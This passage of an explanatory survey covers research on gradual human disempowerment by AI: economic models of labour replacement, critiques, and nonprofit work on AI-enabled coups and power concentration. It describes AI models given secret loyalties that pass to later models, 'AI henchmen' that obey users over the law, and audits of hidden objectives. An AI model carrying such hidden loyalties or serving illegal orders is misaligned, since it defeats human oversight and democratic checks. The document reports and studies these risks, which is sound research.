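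Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Financial markets, already destabilized by AI-driven manipulation, collapse. After years of deepfakes, people no longer trust what they hear, so governments struggle to restore order. Errors in AI systems that had been minor get worse in the turmoil and disrupt hospitals and communications. Governments are too busy at home to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

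The scenario clearly shows how damage in one area makes damage in another harder to repair. It is less convincing on the most distinctive claim, that a fairly modest shock could be enough once society is fragile, because a simultaneous blackout on three continents would be a disaster even for a healthy society. A shock that a resilient society could plainly survive would illustrate the claim better.

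Kasirzadeh answers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. She argues that the modern world is far more interconnected, and that Covid showed how fast a local crisis can become global. The pandemic supports her point about speed, but it is weaker evidence for an irreversible collapse because most economies and governments recovered.

Another objection is that nobody could track so many small disruptions well enough to predict anything. Kasirzadeh considers the complexity a strength, because it directs attention to warning signs that people would miss if they looked only for one rogue machine. She proposes a network of bodies that would each monitor one sector and share their findings, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. The network would work alongside central oversight of the most advanced AI. But her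 reply depends on dynamic models of these feedback loops, which she acknowledges someone still has to build and test against historical data.

### A critique from the social sciences

Petr Jedlička, at the Czech Academy of Sciences in Prague, thinks that Kasirzadeh and *Gradual Disempowerment* neglect how people would respond. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026), published in August, he accuses them of technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt. He objects that in their accounts feedback loops only make things worse, the public hardly resists, and AI spreads in much the same way everywhere.

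He describes several social mechanisms that could slow or redirect the process. One is how people interpret events. A rumour that a bank is failing can ruin a sound bank if enough customers believe it, and expectations about AI could likewise have large effects whether or not they are accurate. Those expectations can also lead to organised resistance, as when English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers later attacked threshing machines, and American screenwriters demanded rules on AI in 2023.

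Jedlička also expects countries to diverge. The European Union's labour protections might soften the effects of job losses, while the Chinese Communist Party could directly control how companies deploy AI. Within each country, some people may become attached to AI companions and carers, while others may see them as a threat to freedom and rebel against them. He imagines the two camps becoming political enemies, as "AI-loyalists" and "anti-AI radicals".

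Together, these reactions could bring about what Jedlička calls a "social singularity". He means the point at which society's reaction to the prospect of AI transforming the world becomes powerful enough to change how AI develops. That point might come before the usual "technological singularity", the threshold at which AI does transform the world, for example by rapidly improving itself.

His complaint about feedback is overstated. Kasirzadeh's diagram of accumulative risk uses a zigzag line to allow for temporary recoveries, and she asks how to recognise when corrective feedback can no longer contain a crisis. Her scenario includes protests, riots and wars, although they only hasten the collapse. Kulveit and colleagues describe their own example of a partly self-fulfilling expectation, which they call "anticipatory disinvestment". If firms and students expect AI to take over a task, they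 invest less in human skill at it, which makes replacing people easier and more necessary.

Kulveit and colleagues also considered why people might fail to notice the danger and stop it. A state that tried to protect jobs would face lobbying from firms that profit from automation, and AI might give governments unprecedented influence over culture, making it harder for citizens to organise. These possibilities explain how resistance could fail, but they don't establish that it usually would. Jedlička is right that a convincing scenario should also explain who would resist, with what resources and at what stage.

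His historical examples support both sides. He concedes that the machine-breakers often had little lasting effect. The screenwriters had more leverage because the studios still needed people to write scripts, but Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to remove that kind of leverage. Resistance may therefore work while employers and governments still depend on people, but fail if it comes later.

The argument about diverging countries is harder to answer because Kulveit and colleagues predict that disempowerment will be "global and permanent". A single large bloc that kept its citizens in control would disprove that prediction. Their general reply is that those who resist replacing people will lose out to those who don't. This is also the issue in MacInnes and Patell's debate over whether states that look after their citizens can survive competition.

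Jedlička's alternative is incomplete, since he gives no procedure for building scenarios from his mechanisms. He also accepts that events could follow the gradual path for years before a sudden revolt. Moon and Boudreaux (2026) model the problem mathematically in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, written for RAND, an American think tank. They recommend tracking the human share of "decisive coalitions", the groups whose agreement is enough to settle a decision. They also recommend regular checks on whether organisations could return decisions to people, which would require keeping enough staff who still know how to make them.

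## Which economists study AI that could replace most human work?

Economists have done the most formal work on one route to disempowerment, the falling value of human labour. They model what happens to wages and growth when machines can do nearly everything people do. Jan Kulveit thinks most of these models leave out the politics that would decide how people fare. He exempts Anton Korinek, whose early work with Joseph Stiglitz influenced *Gradual Disempowerment*.

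### Worker-replacing technological change

Korinek and Stiglitz's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (2017, published as a book chapter in 2018) models worker-replacing technological change with a machine that is a perfect substitute for a worker. Output is Y = F(K, H + M), where K is traditional capital such as buildings and tools, H is human labour and M is machine labour. Because H and M are added, employers have no reason to prefer one to the other, and a person can earn no more than a machine does for the same work.

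Suppose 100 people produce goods worth $10 million a year and earn $60,000 each, so labour receives 60% of income, roughly as in the United States. Then 300 machine workers are added, each as productive as a person. The result depends on whether the other inputs to production can grow too. The table uses a textbook formula in which human and machine labour together always receive 60% of income.

| | Before the machines | Everything else grows fourfold | Everything else stays fixed |
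|---|---|---|---|
| Output | $10 million | $40 million | $23 million |
| Wage per person | $60,000 | $60,000 | $34,500 |
| People's share of income | 60% | 15% | 15% |

If everything else grows, nobody's wage falls, but the human share of income drops to 15% and approaches zero as machines multiply. If everything else stays fixed, wages fall by more than 40% even though output more than doubles. Korinek and Stiglitz expect wages to fall in the long run if production needs something in fixed supply, such as land, whose owners would then collect the gains. Even if wages did not fall, higher land prices could push workers into cheaper housing and longer commutes.

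Kulveit and colleagues make a similar distinction. In "relative disempowerment", people stay comfortable but lose their say over what the economy produces. In "absolute disempowerment", they struggle to afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

Korinek and Stiglitz were fairly hopeful about remedies. In their model, an extra machine adds output equal to its own wage, so the owners of capital or land gain whatever existing labour loses. A tax on land does not reduce the amount of land, so a government could use that gain to compensate workers without shrinking the economy. But they set aside the politics of passing such a tax, which they thought might be the harder question.

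The end of their paper is more speculative and closer to gradual disempowerment. They imagine AI systems that nobody owns and that earn, spend and reproduce. Computing power becomes cheaper every year, whereas raising a child does not, so AI systems gradually outbid people for scarce resources. The human population might then shrink without any famine, because many people feel they can't afford children. Korinek and Stiglitz suggest barring people from selling their land and energy rights to AI systems, which would create a kind of human "reservation". They admit this works only if the AI systems respect property rights. They doubt that people could enforce those rights against far more intelligent machines, any more than a two-year-old could against adults.

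### Korinek at the University of Virginia

Korinek studied financial crises until 2015, when rapid progress in AI led him to change subject. He is now a professor at the University of Virginia, where he co-directs the Economics of Transformative AI Initiative (EconTAI), and he also heads research on transformative AI at Anthropic, according to *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously* (Cole, 2026). The Richmond Fed reports that he launched EconTAI in August 2025. The initiative runs workshops in which university staff and students from any field plan for scenarios of rapid AI progress. Korinek also has ties to AI governance research, and listed GovAI among his affiliations in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024).

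Korinek's most useful result for disempowerment researchers may be about when automation lowers wages. He and Donghyun Suh simulated an economy that automates a growing share of its tasks. In the simulation, wages rise at first because the tasks that still need people hold back production, and employers pay more for them. After about 80% of tasks are automated, too few are left to keep workers scarce, so wages plummet and nearly all the gains go to capital. Korinek presented the result at the San Diego workshop in December 2025, in a lecture called *The Economics of Transformative AI*.

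Korinek told the audience that the 80% figure depends on the numbers he and Suh chose. The pattern matters more, because it means that years of rising wages would not show that workers are safe. Voters might see little reason to act while they still had the bargaining power. In September 2026, Korinek told Cole that AI was not yet visible in national economic statistics.

In other work, Korinek and three co-authors found that fully automating AI research could cause explosive economic growth within as little as three years. Better AI would design better software and chips, which would allow more and better AI. Automating office work alone would have a much smaller effect, because Korinek estimates that only 10–20% of the economy is purely cognitive. He expects investors to respond by spending heavily on robots.

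A government that relies on taxing wages would lose much of its revenue if wages collapsed. Korinek and Lee Lockwood, both at Virginia, propose moving first to taxes on consumption and eventually to taxes on the accumulation of AI capital.

### The NBER network and Stanford

The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private nonprofit that circulates much of the profession's new work, has given the subject a place in mainstream economics. It held a two-day meeting at Stanford in September 2025, with support from the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Microsoft, according to NBER's *Economics of Transformative AI Workshop, Fall 2025* (2025). Korinek organised it with Ajay Agrawal, a professor of strategic management at the University of Toronto, and Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford Digital Economy Lab.

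The three organisers then edited the papers into a book of sixteen studies, *The Economics of Transformative AI* (Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, 2026), published in September 2026. They asked contributors to suppose that such technology exists and to work out what would follow in their own speciality, so economists who doubt the forecasts could also take part.

*The Digitalist Papers Volume 2* (2025), a collection of essays for policymakers from Brynjolfsson's Stanford Digital Economy Lab, covers the same subject. One contributor is Betsey Stevenson of the University of Michigan, a former chief economist at the US Department of Labor. According to McCourt's *Stanford Digital Economy Lab Releases "The Digitalist Papers, Volume 2"*, she argues that if work lost its value, society would have to find new sources of purpose and trust as well as income.

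Charles I. Jones came to AI through the study of long-run growth. In his 1995 model, technological progress depends on population because only people can do research. He now works with Korinek at Anthropic. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) includes an extreme scenario in which labour's share of US income falls from 60% to 45% by 2030. Output in that scenario is about a third higher than it would be without AI, so workers' total income hardly changes. Alex Tabarrok welcomed this point in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie* (2026) because it suggests that governments may need to redistribute less than the falling share implies. Steady income is reassuring about living standards, but a smaller share can still reduce workers' influence, because they compete with everyone else's money when they bid for land or pay for political campaigns.

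### Could AGI raise wages?

Pascual Restrepo of Yale University, who also sits on Anthropic's economic advisory council, wrote *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo 2025), a chapter in the NBER book. He assumes that computers can eventually do every kind of valuable work, that each kind requires some amount of computing power, and that the supply of computing power keeps growing. He divides work into two kinds. Economic growth requires more and more "bottleneck" work, such as producing energy, making decisions or policing, but can continue with a fixed amount of "supplementary" work, which might include crafts, hospitality and academic economics.

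In this model, computers eventually take on all the bottleneck work. People may keep some of the supplementary work, because the computing power needed to replace them is worth more elsewhere. But nobody will pay a person more for either kind of work than it would cost to have a computer do it. Wages therefore stop growing with the economy, and labour's share of income falls towards zero.

Restrepo illustrates the scale with estimates of computing power. A human brain may perform 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second, and computers might one day perform 10<sup>54</sup> in total. Ten billion brains at the upper estimate would supply 10<sup>28</sup>, a negligible fraction of that total. However, he estimates present computing capacity at about 10<sup>21</sup>, equivalent to between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. His result describes where such an economy ends up, which could be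 very far from where it is today.

Restrepo also concludes that total wages would be higher than before AGI. If a cross-section of workers set up a zone without AGI and went on producing as they always had, they would earn what they used to earn. If an efficient market employs them outside the zone instead, their work there must be worth at least as much. Some occupations could still lose badly, especially if the main limit on automation is progress in algorithms. In that case, wages for a skill would drop suddenly when AI mastered the last task that required it.

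The proof holds only if computing power and human skill are the sole scarce resources. Otherwise the people in the zone would have to bid against AI companies for land and energy, as in the right-hand column of the table. Restrepo thinks this problem is limited, because AGI would also help expand the supply of both. Korinek said in San Diego that he expected wages to fall faster than energy prices, and growing food takes a lot of energy. The two economists agree that labour's share would collapse, but living standards would depend on how quickly AI can make other resources plentiful.

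They also differ on economic growth. Restrepo finds that it doesn't explode even if AI does all the science, because he assumes AI doesn't affect how fast computing power grows. Korinek and his co-authors assume AI can speed up the growth of computing power.

Restrepo also argues that work has given people the sense that others depend on them, but that "in the AGI world, we would not be missed." He cites *The Intelligence Curse*, in which Drago and Laine ask what governments would do with citizens nobody would miss. His own model doesn't address that question. In it, computers take over policing and national security, so the people in his AGI-free zone could keep their land only if whoever controlled the machines allowed it.

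### What the models hold fixed

Kulveit (2026) says in *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* that that gap is typical of the field. An economist reduces a complicated world to perhaps ten numbers and a few equations. Kulveit thinks the mathematics is usually right and the hard part is choosing what to leave out. Economists made those choices for an economy run by humans, and some are so familiar that nobody states them.

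One assumption Kulveit questions is that people's preferences are their own and fairly stable. He compares people among far more capable AI systems to a five-year-old living with parents. The parents can change what the child wants without force, by explaining consequences or offering new experiences. Laws protect children from some kinds of influence, and adults might come to need similar protection. If AI systems can shape what people want, a market that satisfies those wants no longer shows that people are in charge.

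Standard models also assume secure property. Kulveit writes that in practice a property right is often a row in a database that a state is willing to enforce, and that colonial and communist governments have shown how easily that can change. An economist who assumes that people will live off their shares after AGI is therefore also assuming that whoever holds power will continue to enforce their property rights.

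AI may also make capital and labour harder to tell apart. Owners can buy and copy AI systems like machines, but the systems can also learn and make decisions like workers. If some AI systems own wealth and pursue their own goals, their spending counts as consumption, and the economy could grow by serving them.

Kulveit also disputes a common argument for optimism, which relies on comparative advantage. This is the principle that two parties gain from trade even if one is better at everything, because time spent on one task is time lost to another. An AI system that can start another copy of itself loses very little time. The principle still holds, but human wages could be thousands of times below today's minimum wage, and at that level slow human workers might not be worth the trouble of employing. Restrepo also rejects the idea that comparative advantage would reserve essential work for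 people, but he proves that total wages rise, which rules out such a collapse unless other resources are scarce.

Kulveit accepts narrow models whose authors say clearly where they apply, but he objects when people treat them as forecasts. A sound paper can lead to an unsound headline when the conclusion depends on many assumptions. For example, if a conclusion needs ten independent assumptions, each with a 60% chance of being right, it has only a 0.6% chance of holding. These numbers are invented, and real assumptions are rarely independent.

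### The economists' reply

A commenter on the essay gave what is probably the best defence, asking which conclusions fail once AI systems can consume or change people's preferences, since predictions of explosive growth or a shrinking labour share still seem to hold. Kulveit pointed to Daron Acemoglu's forecast of a very small effect on growth and to Philip Trammell's *Capital in the 22nd Century*, and named Korinek as the main example of an economist who avoids these mistakes.

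Korinek and Restrepo predict that labour's share of income will fall towards zero even if property remains secure and preferences remain stable. If those assumptions fail, people would probably have less influence, so these simple models may understate how much influence people would lose.

Some economists have also begun to study what Kulveit says is missing. Almost a decade earlier, Korinek and Stiglitz had already considered AI systems as consumers and questioned whether property rights would hold. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) lists decision-making power and safety risks among nine "Grand Challenges". Hadfield and Koh (2025) wrote a chapter on an economy of AI agents for the NBER book. *Economic Policy for AGI* (Jacobs and Imas, 2026) judges policies partly by whether they strengthen democracy.

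The defence is weaker for the proposed remedies. Taxes on land or AI capital, and Restrepo's suggestions of a universal income or public ownership of computing power, all need a government willing and able to take money from the owners of AI. Disempowerment researchers doubt that such a government would survive once it no longer needed its citizens' work, and none of these models settles the question.

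Few economists study AI that could replace most human work. Kulveit wished there were "more than 5-10" engaging seriously with the world after AGI. Many more are concerned about AI's economic impact. In July 2026, more than 200 economists and other researchers, including 15 Nobel laureates, called for new policies and institutions to deal with it, according to Reuters' *Over 200 experts call for urgent action to tackle AI's economic impact* (2026). But signing a statement takes less time than building a model and carries less professional risk. An economist who replied to Kulveit called publishing academic papers on transformative AI "a nightmare", because reviewers dislike unfamiliar assumptions and editors are cautious. Small changes to established models are much easier to publish, so young economists who need publications have a reason to keep the assumptions that Kulveit wants them to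 question.

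## Which nonprofits work on AI-enabled concentration of power?

Taxing AI capital or paying everyone an income requires a government that still answers to its citizens. A few nonprofits study how a small group could use AI to capture such a government, or become so powerful that the government no longer mattered. Forethought, in Oxford, has done the most to describe the danger, and the Institute for Law & AI has a detailed proposal for reducing it. Other groups work on parts of the problem, such as detecting whether someone has tampered with a model.

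### Forethought

Max Dalton, the philosopher William MacAskill, Tom Davidson and Amrit Sidhu-Brar started Forethought in 2024 to study how the world should handle a rapid transition to AI far more capable than people. It had 15 staff by summer 2026, according to its job advertisement *Operations Associate / Manager*, and offices in Oxford and Berkeley. Its founders took inspiration from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which is now closed.

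Power concentration is one of several topics Forethought studies. In September and October 2026, it posted essays on the surveillance of space probes and on how quickly AI could speed up its own development. Davidson, who used to work at Open Philanthropy and the UK's AI Security Institute, divides his research between coups and the speed of AI progress. His colleague Rose Hadshar wrote 80,000 Hours' profile of extreme power concentration. On its fundraising page, *Donate*, Forethought counts it as a success that 80,000 Hours now ranks this problem second on its list. The ranking is good evidence of Forethought's influence, but weaker evidence that outsiders have checked the argument and agree with it.

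Forethought also tries to bring other people into the area. Its *Expression of interest (power concentration)* offered newcomers seed funding, introductions to funders, calls with experts and help setting up a project. Forethought was looking for people who knew about subjects such as national security, information security or competition law, and who would take very advanced AI seriously, but they didn't need a plan. That call closed in February 2026, but Forethought's *Careers* page lists a similar form with no deadline. 80,000 Hours sends its readers to Forethought's form, and Forethought refers some of them to other researchers.

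Forethought's staff mentor newcomers on broader questions of AI strategy through MATS. It also planned to pilot a programme in late 2026 for people who would found new organisations based on its research. One employee, Stefan Torges, already looks for people to carry out Forethought's ideas, and concentrates on preventing coups.

### The argument about coups

Davidson, Hadshar and Lukas Finnveden published *AI-Enabled Coups* in 2025. Davidson explained it that August on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, in the episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. The report builds on the point that rulers and plotters have always needed the cooperation of people who might refuse, and AI could remove that need.

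Other large undertakings have depended on cooperation too. 80,000 Hours points out that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and Amazon needs 1.5 million. It is hard to buy that much human labour, because people have particular skills, dislike some tasks and become harder to organise in large numbers. In an interview with 80,000 Hours in March 2026, Hadshar argued that few of these limits apply to AI, since an owner with enough computing power can run more copies. Wealth would then translate much more quickly into the ability to get things done.

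The next issue is whom the copies obey. A head of state might have military systems trained to be loyal to the leader personally rather than to the constitution. Or the head of an AI company might give its models a secret loyalty, which they could pass on to later models that they help build. Governments that bought those later models would then be using systems with the same secret loyalty.

A coup might not require a fully automated army. 80,000 Hours cites Dahomey, where 60 soldiers overthrew the president in 1967, and Ghana, where ten carried out a coup in 1981. Small forces can win if everyone else believes they have already won, and AI might help create that impression. But Dahomey and Ghana had both been through several coups in the preceding years, whereas mature democracies almost never have them. The examples are therefore weak evidence of how a country with strong courts and a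 free press would respond.

Hadshar's interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, objected that armies are notoriously slow to buy new technology. Hadshar found this more worrying than reassuring, because an army that adopts AI slowly gets little practice at vetting it and might then rush when a rival pulls ahead. Another problem is that if one company's models were far better than everyone else's, only those models might be able to check themselves. This is a reasonable answer, though it depends on a sudden rush that has not happened yet.

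### Which route matters most?

Researchers who agree that power could become concentrated disagree about how. Some mainly fear deliberate power grabs, while others worry more about gradual disempowerment or the intelligence curse that Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine described. Hadshar and Davidson both take all these routes seriously, but Hadshar gives more weight than Davidson to wealth and to people's ability to understand what is going on.

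The disagreement affects what people work on. Finding a secret loyalty in an AI system could stop a coup, but it wouldn't help citizens whose government no longer had reasons to listen to them, which could happen even if every AI system worked as documented.

The case for prioritising power grabs is that a person who wants power will look for ways around each safeguard, while an economic trend will not. A grab could also be quick. If AI systems became able to improve themselves rapidly, one developer might get so far ahead that institutions had no time to react. Hadshar agrees that strategic actors are probably the more worrying kind of threat, but she thinks a power grab may come only at the end of a long, messy process. By then, the organisation that seizes power may be one that doesn't exist today, and current plans for protecting the US government may no longer apply.

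The economic route can be hard to picture in a rich democracy. Qureshi asked why anyone would take back voting rights that people had spent decades winning. Hadshar doesn't expect that to happen. In the future she describes, elections continue, but parties choose candidates with help from biased AI systems run by large technology companies. Nobody has a job, so voters support whoever promises the most generous payments. A few owners settle foreign policy and investment among themselves, and most people accept this because they are getting richer.

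Hadshar also suggests that Norway may have succeeded because it depends less on oil than other producers, a less comforting explanation than the strong institutions that Drago and Laine credit. By her rough figures, Norway gets only about 30% of its revenue from oil, compared with about 70% in the Gulf states and 90% in Equatorial Guinea. If that share is what matters, a democracy that drew almost all its revenue from AI would be in more danger than Norway was. We can't tell from these cases which explanation is right, because Norway had both stronger institutions and a smaller share.

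Timing also complicates the economic route. Manual work may be harder to automate than office work, so some workers could gain bargaining power before they lose it. Hadshar hopes people would use this period to strengthen their institutions, but wages rise temporarily in Anton Korinek's simulation, which suggests people might feel no urgency to do so.

Hadshar sees less conflict with research on gradual disempowerment. Researchers in that area told her it was arbitrary to study only cases in which humans end up in charge. She largely agrees, but keeps the restriction because it makes the problem smaller. The more substantial difference is that disempowerment researchers think more about forces that nobody directs, while people who study coups think more about strategy. She wants research to cover both.

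Among those most concerned with deliberate power grabs, some fear the head of an AI company and others a head of state. Which threat is greater depends partly on how fast AI improves. A company's leader would probably need a large technical lead over competitors. A head of state could seize power even if several suppliers were equally good, provided that none of them refused to build AI systems loyal to that leader personally and that the courts and legislature were already weak. Slow progress would therefore make a coup by a company's leader less likely but would do little to rule out one by a head of state.

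Qureshi asked whom people should trust if they had to choose between unchecked companies and an overly powerful government. Hadshar thought there was no robust answer. Some people would prefer Google as a world dictator because they consider governments incompetent, and others would prefer the US government because it is accountable to voters and courts.

### The Institute for Law & AI

The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, wants AI systems that replace officials to refuse illegal orders, as those officials can. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan et al., 2025) proposes that the law should require this of AI agents in high-stakes settings, above all in government. It defines an AI agent as a system that can do anything at a computer as well as a human expert can.

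They contrast law-following agents with "AI henchmen", which serve their user loyally and obey the law only when the consequences of breaking it would be too severe, like a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit. Henchmen could be better criminals than people, since they would not betray their employer for a shorter sentence and someone could erase their memories. Many customers might want them, because every legal restriction reduces what an agent can do for its user. Developers who left the matter to the market would then have a reason to supply them.

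*Law-Following AI* describes a fictional case set in 2032, in which a president who is losing an election secretly orders a team of military AI agents to kill the opposing candidate. The agents hack the candidate's self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge. Human officers would have had a duty to refuse, and at least some might have done so or told a journalist.

The proposal has a legal part and a technical part. The legal part would make AI agents "legal actors", with duties but without the rights of a person. To the objection that an agent is only a tool, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan's group replies that if a knife could detect that it was about to be used for murder and retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) compares this idea of duties without personhood with existing legal categories, including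 one in Spain, and asks whether the technical part is feasible.

Developers would have to build AI agents to refuse unlawful instructions, and a government department might have to show that an agent obeys the law before using it. The alternative, punishing wrongdoing afterwards, is already a weak check on governments because officials often have immunity and presidents can pardon them. It would be even weaker for AI agents, because the threat of prison wouldn't deter them.

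The institute brought more than forty scholars to Cambridge in August 2025 to test the idea. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that they disagreed about whether ordinary lawsuits could keep private companies' AI agents within the law. Few disputed that lawsuits would deter a government's AI agents less than they deter its human staff. The case for the idea is therefore strongest in government, which is also where it matters most for power concentration.

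The institute's article gives priority to constitutional law, criminal law and the basic rules on injuring others, and would let AI agents take some legal risks rather than require perfect obedience. People resent strict enforcement even of rules they support, such as traffic laws, and legislators wrote some rules without expecting anyone to apply them every time.

The hardest cases involve orders that look lawful. In its 2026 *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration*, Longview Philanthropy asks what a model should do with an apparently valid order that it believes a court would overturn. Suppose a president tells AI agents to freeze an opposition party's bank accounts under an emergency law, and attaches a signed opinion from government lawyers. If the agents refuse, they block an elected government because of a guess about how a court would rule, but if they obey, the election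 may be over before a court hears the case.

The Cambridge participants discussed having agents predict what courts would decide. AI has rapidly improved at legal work. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B in law school exams in 2022, and by spring 2025 o3 was earning several A+ grades. But published judgments often leave out part of the court's reasoning, which limits what a model can learn from them. Someone would also have to decide in advance whether an agent should follow a law's wording or its purpose, and better exam results don't determine who that should be.

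Automation also makes the choice more consequential. If ten thousand officials received the president's order, some would probably obey and others would resign, delay or call a lawyer. Ten thousand copies of one model would probably all respond in much the same way, so a single decision by its developer could stop an abuse completely or remove all resistance to it.

Law-following AI would also do little to stop a leader who changes the law first. An agent would enforce a statute that concentrated power as readily as any other statute, unless a higher law forbade it. And the proposal depends on progress in alignment. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that developers do not yet know how to make agents reliably do what their users intend, and making them reliably obey a large body of law is unlikely to be easier.

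### Why alignment groups are on the list

80,000 Hours names six organisations that have worked on or are interested in extreme power concentration. Two of them, Apollo Research and Redwood Research, are better known for work on alignment. Apollo tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and Redwood designs safeguards meant to hold even if a model tries to get around them. Both are mainly concerned with AI systems that pursue goals their developers never intended.

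Their methods also apply to goals that someone planted deliberately, because these look much the same to an auditor as hidden goals that arose by accident. An auditor might test a model in many situations to see whom it favours, study its internal workings, or search its training data for signs of tampering. Researchers have trained models with hidden objectives to practise auditing on. Those objectives were basic and easy to find, so they show that the threat is possible, but not how hard a serious attempt would be to detect.

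Unlike an accidental goal, a planted loyalty is put in the model by someone who may also control the audit. A company head could restrict what auditors see or alter the training records. In its call, Longview therefore asks for security measures as well as better tests. One such measure is to record a digital fingerprint of each model with an independent registry, so that outsiders can tell whether anyone has changed it.

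80,000 Hours doesn't specify what Apollo or Redwood has done on power concentration. Redwood's connection is clearer than Apollo's because Finnveden, who co-wrote the coups report, is a research analyst there. Forethought also lists Redwood as a collaborator. Forethought has worked with AI companies on ways to audit models for secret loyalties. This work requires the companies' cooperation, though it is meant to guard against their leaders, among others.

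### Better judgement, and lock-in

Hadshar would prioritise protecting people's ability to understand what is happening, since that would help against every route to concentrated power. Hadshar's examples include using AI for fact-checking and forecasting, and giving courts, legislatures and investigative journalists access to the best models. The Future of Life Foundation, a separate organisation from the Future of Life Institute, has run a fellowship on using AI to improve human reasoning. Forethought's research on such tools informed the fellowship's call for applicants.

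Qureshi doubted that the problem needed solving. She cited research, co-written by the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, which found that most people still got their news from mainstream sources and were harder to mislead than many feared. Hadshar replied that people will increasingly rely on AI to filter information because events will move too fast to follow otherwise, and that a slight bias in the filter could be difficult to notice. She accepts that things may turn out fine, and that AI could make the truth much easier to find, but she worries about the gap between ordinary users and governments or companies with better models, more data and far more computing power.

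Formation Research works on lock-in, the possibility that a regime or a set of values becomes so entrenched that nobody can change it. Past dictatorships have not lasted. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany, and the Soviet Union fell behind rivals that organised their societies differently. A government that ruled the whole world would have no rivals to defeat or outcompete it. AI systems might also preserve a leader's aims after the leader died, or enforce a deal among several powers to divide the world's resources permanently.

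Hadshar distrusts predictions that anything will last forever, and thinks people may fail to imagine how a regime with such concentrated power could end. She doesn't think the case for action depends on permanence, since even ten years under such a regime would be worth preventing. Permanence matters more to someone choosing between this work and preventing human extinction, which certainly can't be undone. She answers that far fewer people work on power concentration, so one more can make a bigger difference.

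### Could the work backfire?

Publishing research on how to seize power might help somebody do it. For this reason, 80,000 Hours advises most people to keep the risk of power concentration in mind but not work on it directly. The research could also provoke opposition from those who stand to gain from concentrated power, or start a scramble if leaders came to believe that their rivals were planning to take control and decided to move first.

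Part of the reply is to publish carefully. Hadshar recommends keeping public work abstract and considering what its likely readers already know. Someone without technical training is unlikely to give the head of an AI company a new idea, but might give one to the ruler of a country with little AI expertise. 80,000 Hours also prefers work on defences, such as audits and transparency rules, because a detailed description of a threat is easier to misuse.

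Hadshar first wrote her 80,000 Hours profile about AI-enabled coups, then broadened it to extreme power concentration. She had come to care more about other routes to it, and she wanted a duller title that people would be less likely to fight over. "Boring is good," she told Qureshi. Almost everyone would lose if a few people took control, so a broad coalition should be possible, unless one political party comes to see the issue as the other party's.

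These precautions work better against the risks of giving instructions and stirring up party politics than against the risk of a scramble for power. A leader can fear that a rival is about to seize power without reading a detailed method for doing it, and a mild title won't remove that fear. Verifiable information about what each side is doing might remove it, which is an argument for the transparency measures that Hadshar favours.

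Defences can also shift power without making it less concentrated. Government oversight of AI companies makes a company coup harder, but gives officials more control over the technology. Even audits for secret loyalties have this problem. Hadshar imagines a well-meaning company that secretly builds in a way to switch off its models if a government uses them to seize power. An audit would find and remove that protection. Longview warns applicants that governments could use the same checks to control how companies train their models, and asks applicants to explain how their projects might go wrong. Hadshar compares designing defences to drafting the US Constitution, in which each new check on power needed another to limit it.

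## Which think tanks and nonprofits plan for the social transition?

Preventing a power grab would not settle how people get an income, or how much say they have, once AI does much of the work. A few small organisations are designing policies for that situation. Some want to pay everyone a share of the income from AI, while others want to keep people useful enough to earn their own living. Still others work on how citizens make decisions together, or on how governments would have to change.

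### Sharing the income from AI

The Windfall Trust began as a plan for a fund, which Anna Yelizarova worked on at the Future of Life Institute. According to the institute, the fund would pay the most economically vulnerable people first and build up to a minimum income for everyone on Earth. In late 2024, the institute was turning the project into a separate nonprofit.

The Trust now calls itself a "policy accelerator". IACC's *Adrian Brown*, a profile of the Trust's chief executive for an anti-corruption conference, describes the Trust's work as helping governments prepare for job losses, concentrated wealth and a shrinking tax base. Its main product is a collection of policy proposals. Windfall Trust's *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas* presents the collection as a starting point for governments, which it says have no plan for large-scale job losses. The proposals include retraining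 workers and "Universal Basic Capital", which would give people assets as well as wages or benefits. In July 2026 the Trust helped run a two-day workshop in Washington for 46 leaders from AI companies, trade unions and other organisations. Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future* reports that participants worked backwards from two very different economic scenarios to steps worth taking that year. The Trust's newsletter has over 1,000 subscribers.

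In *The Missing Institution*, Yelizarova argues for a global dividend, a regular payment to every person from a fund that owns part of the AI economy. She defends it on the grounds that AI companies build on public data and centuries of accumulated knowledge. She also thinks national programmes would leave out the countries most at risk. If robots undercut even the lowest wages, companies may bring factories home, and poor countries would lose the export jobs that have usually made countries richer.

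At the San Diego workshop, Yelizarova claimed that a global basic income would be enormously expensive, and a reader replied that 1% of AI companies might pay for it. The rough numbers in the table help to settle this. The table assumes 8.3 billion people and world output of about $120 trillion a year, and takes its payment levels from two existing schemes that Yelizarova describes. Alaska pays residents from oil revenue, and the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians pays its members from casino revenue.

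| Yearly payment per person | Existing example | Cost for the whole world | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | Alaska, low end | $8.3 trillion | 7% |
| $2,000 | Alaska, high end | $17 trillion | 14% |
| $6,000 | Eastern Band of Cherokee, low end | $50 trillion | 42% |
| $12,000 | Eastern Band of Cherokee, high end | $100 trillion | 83% |

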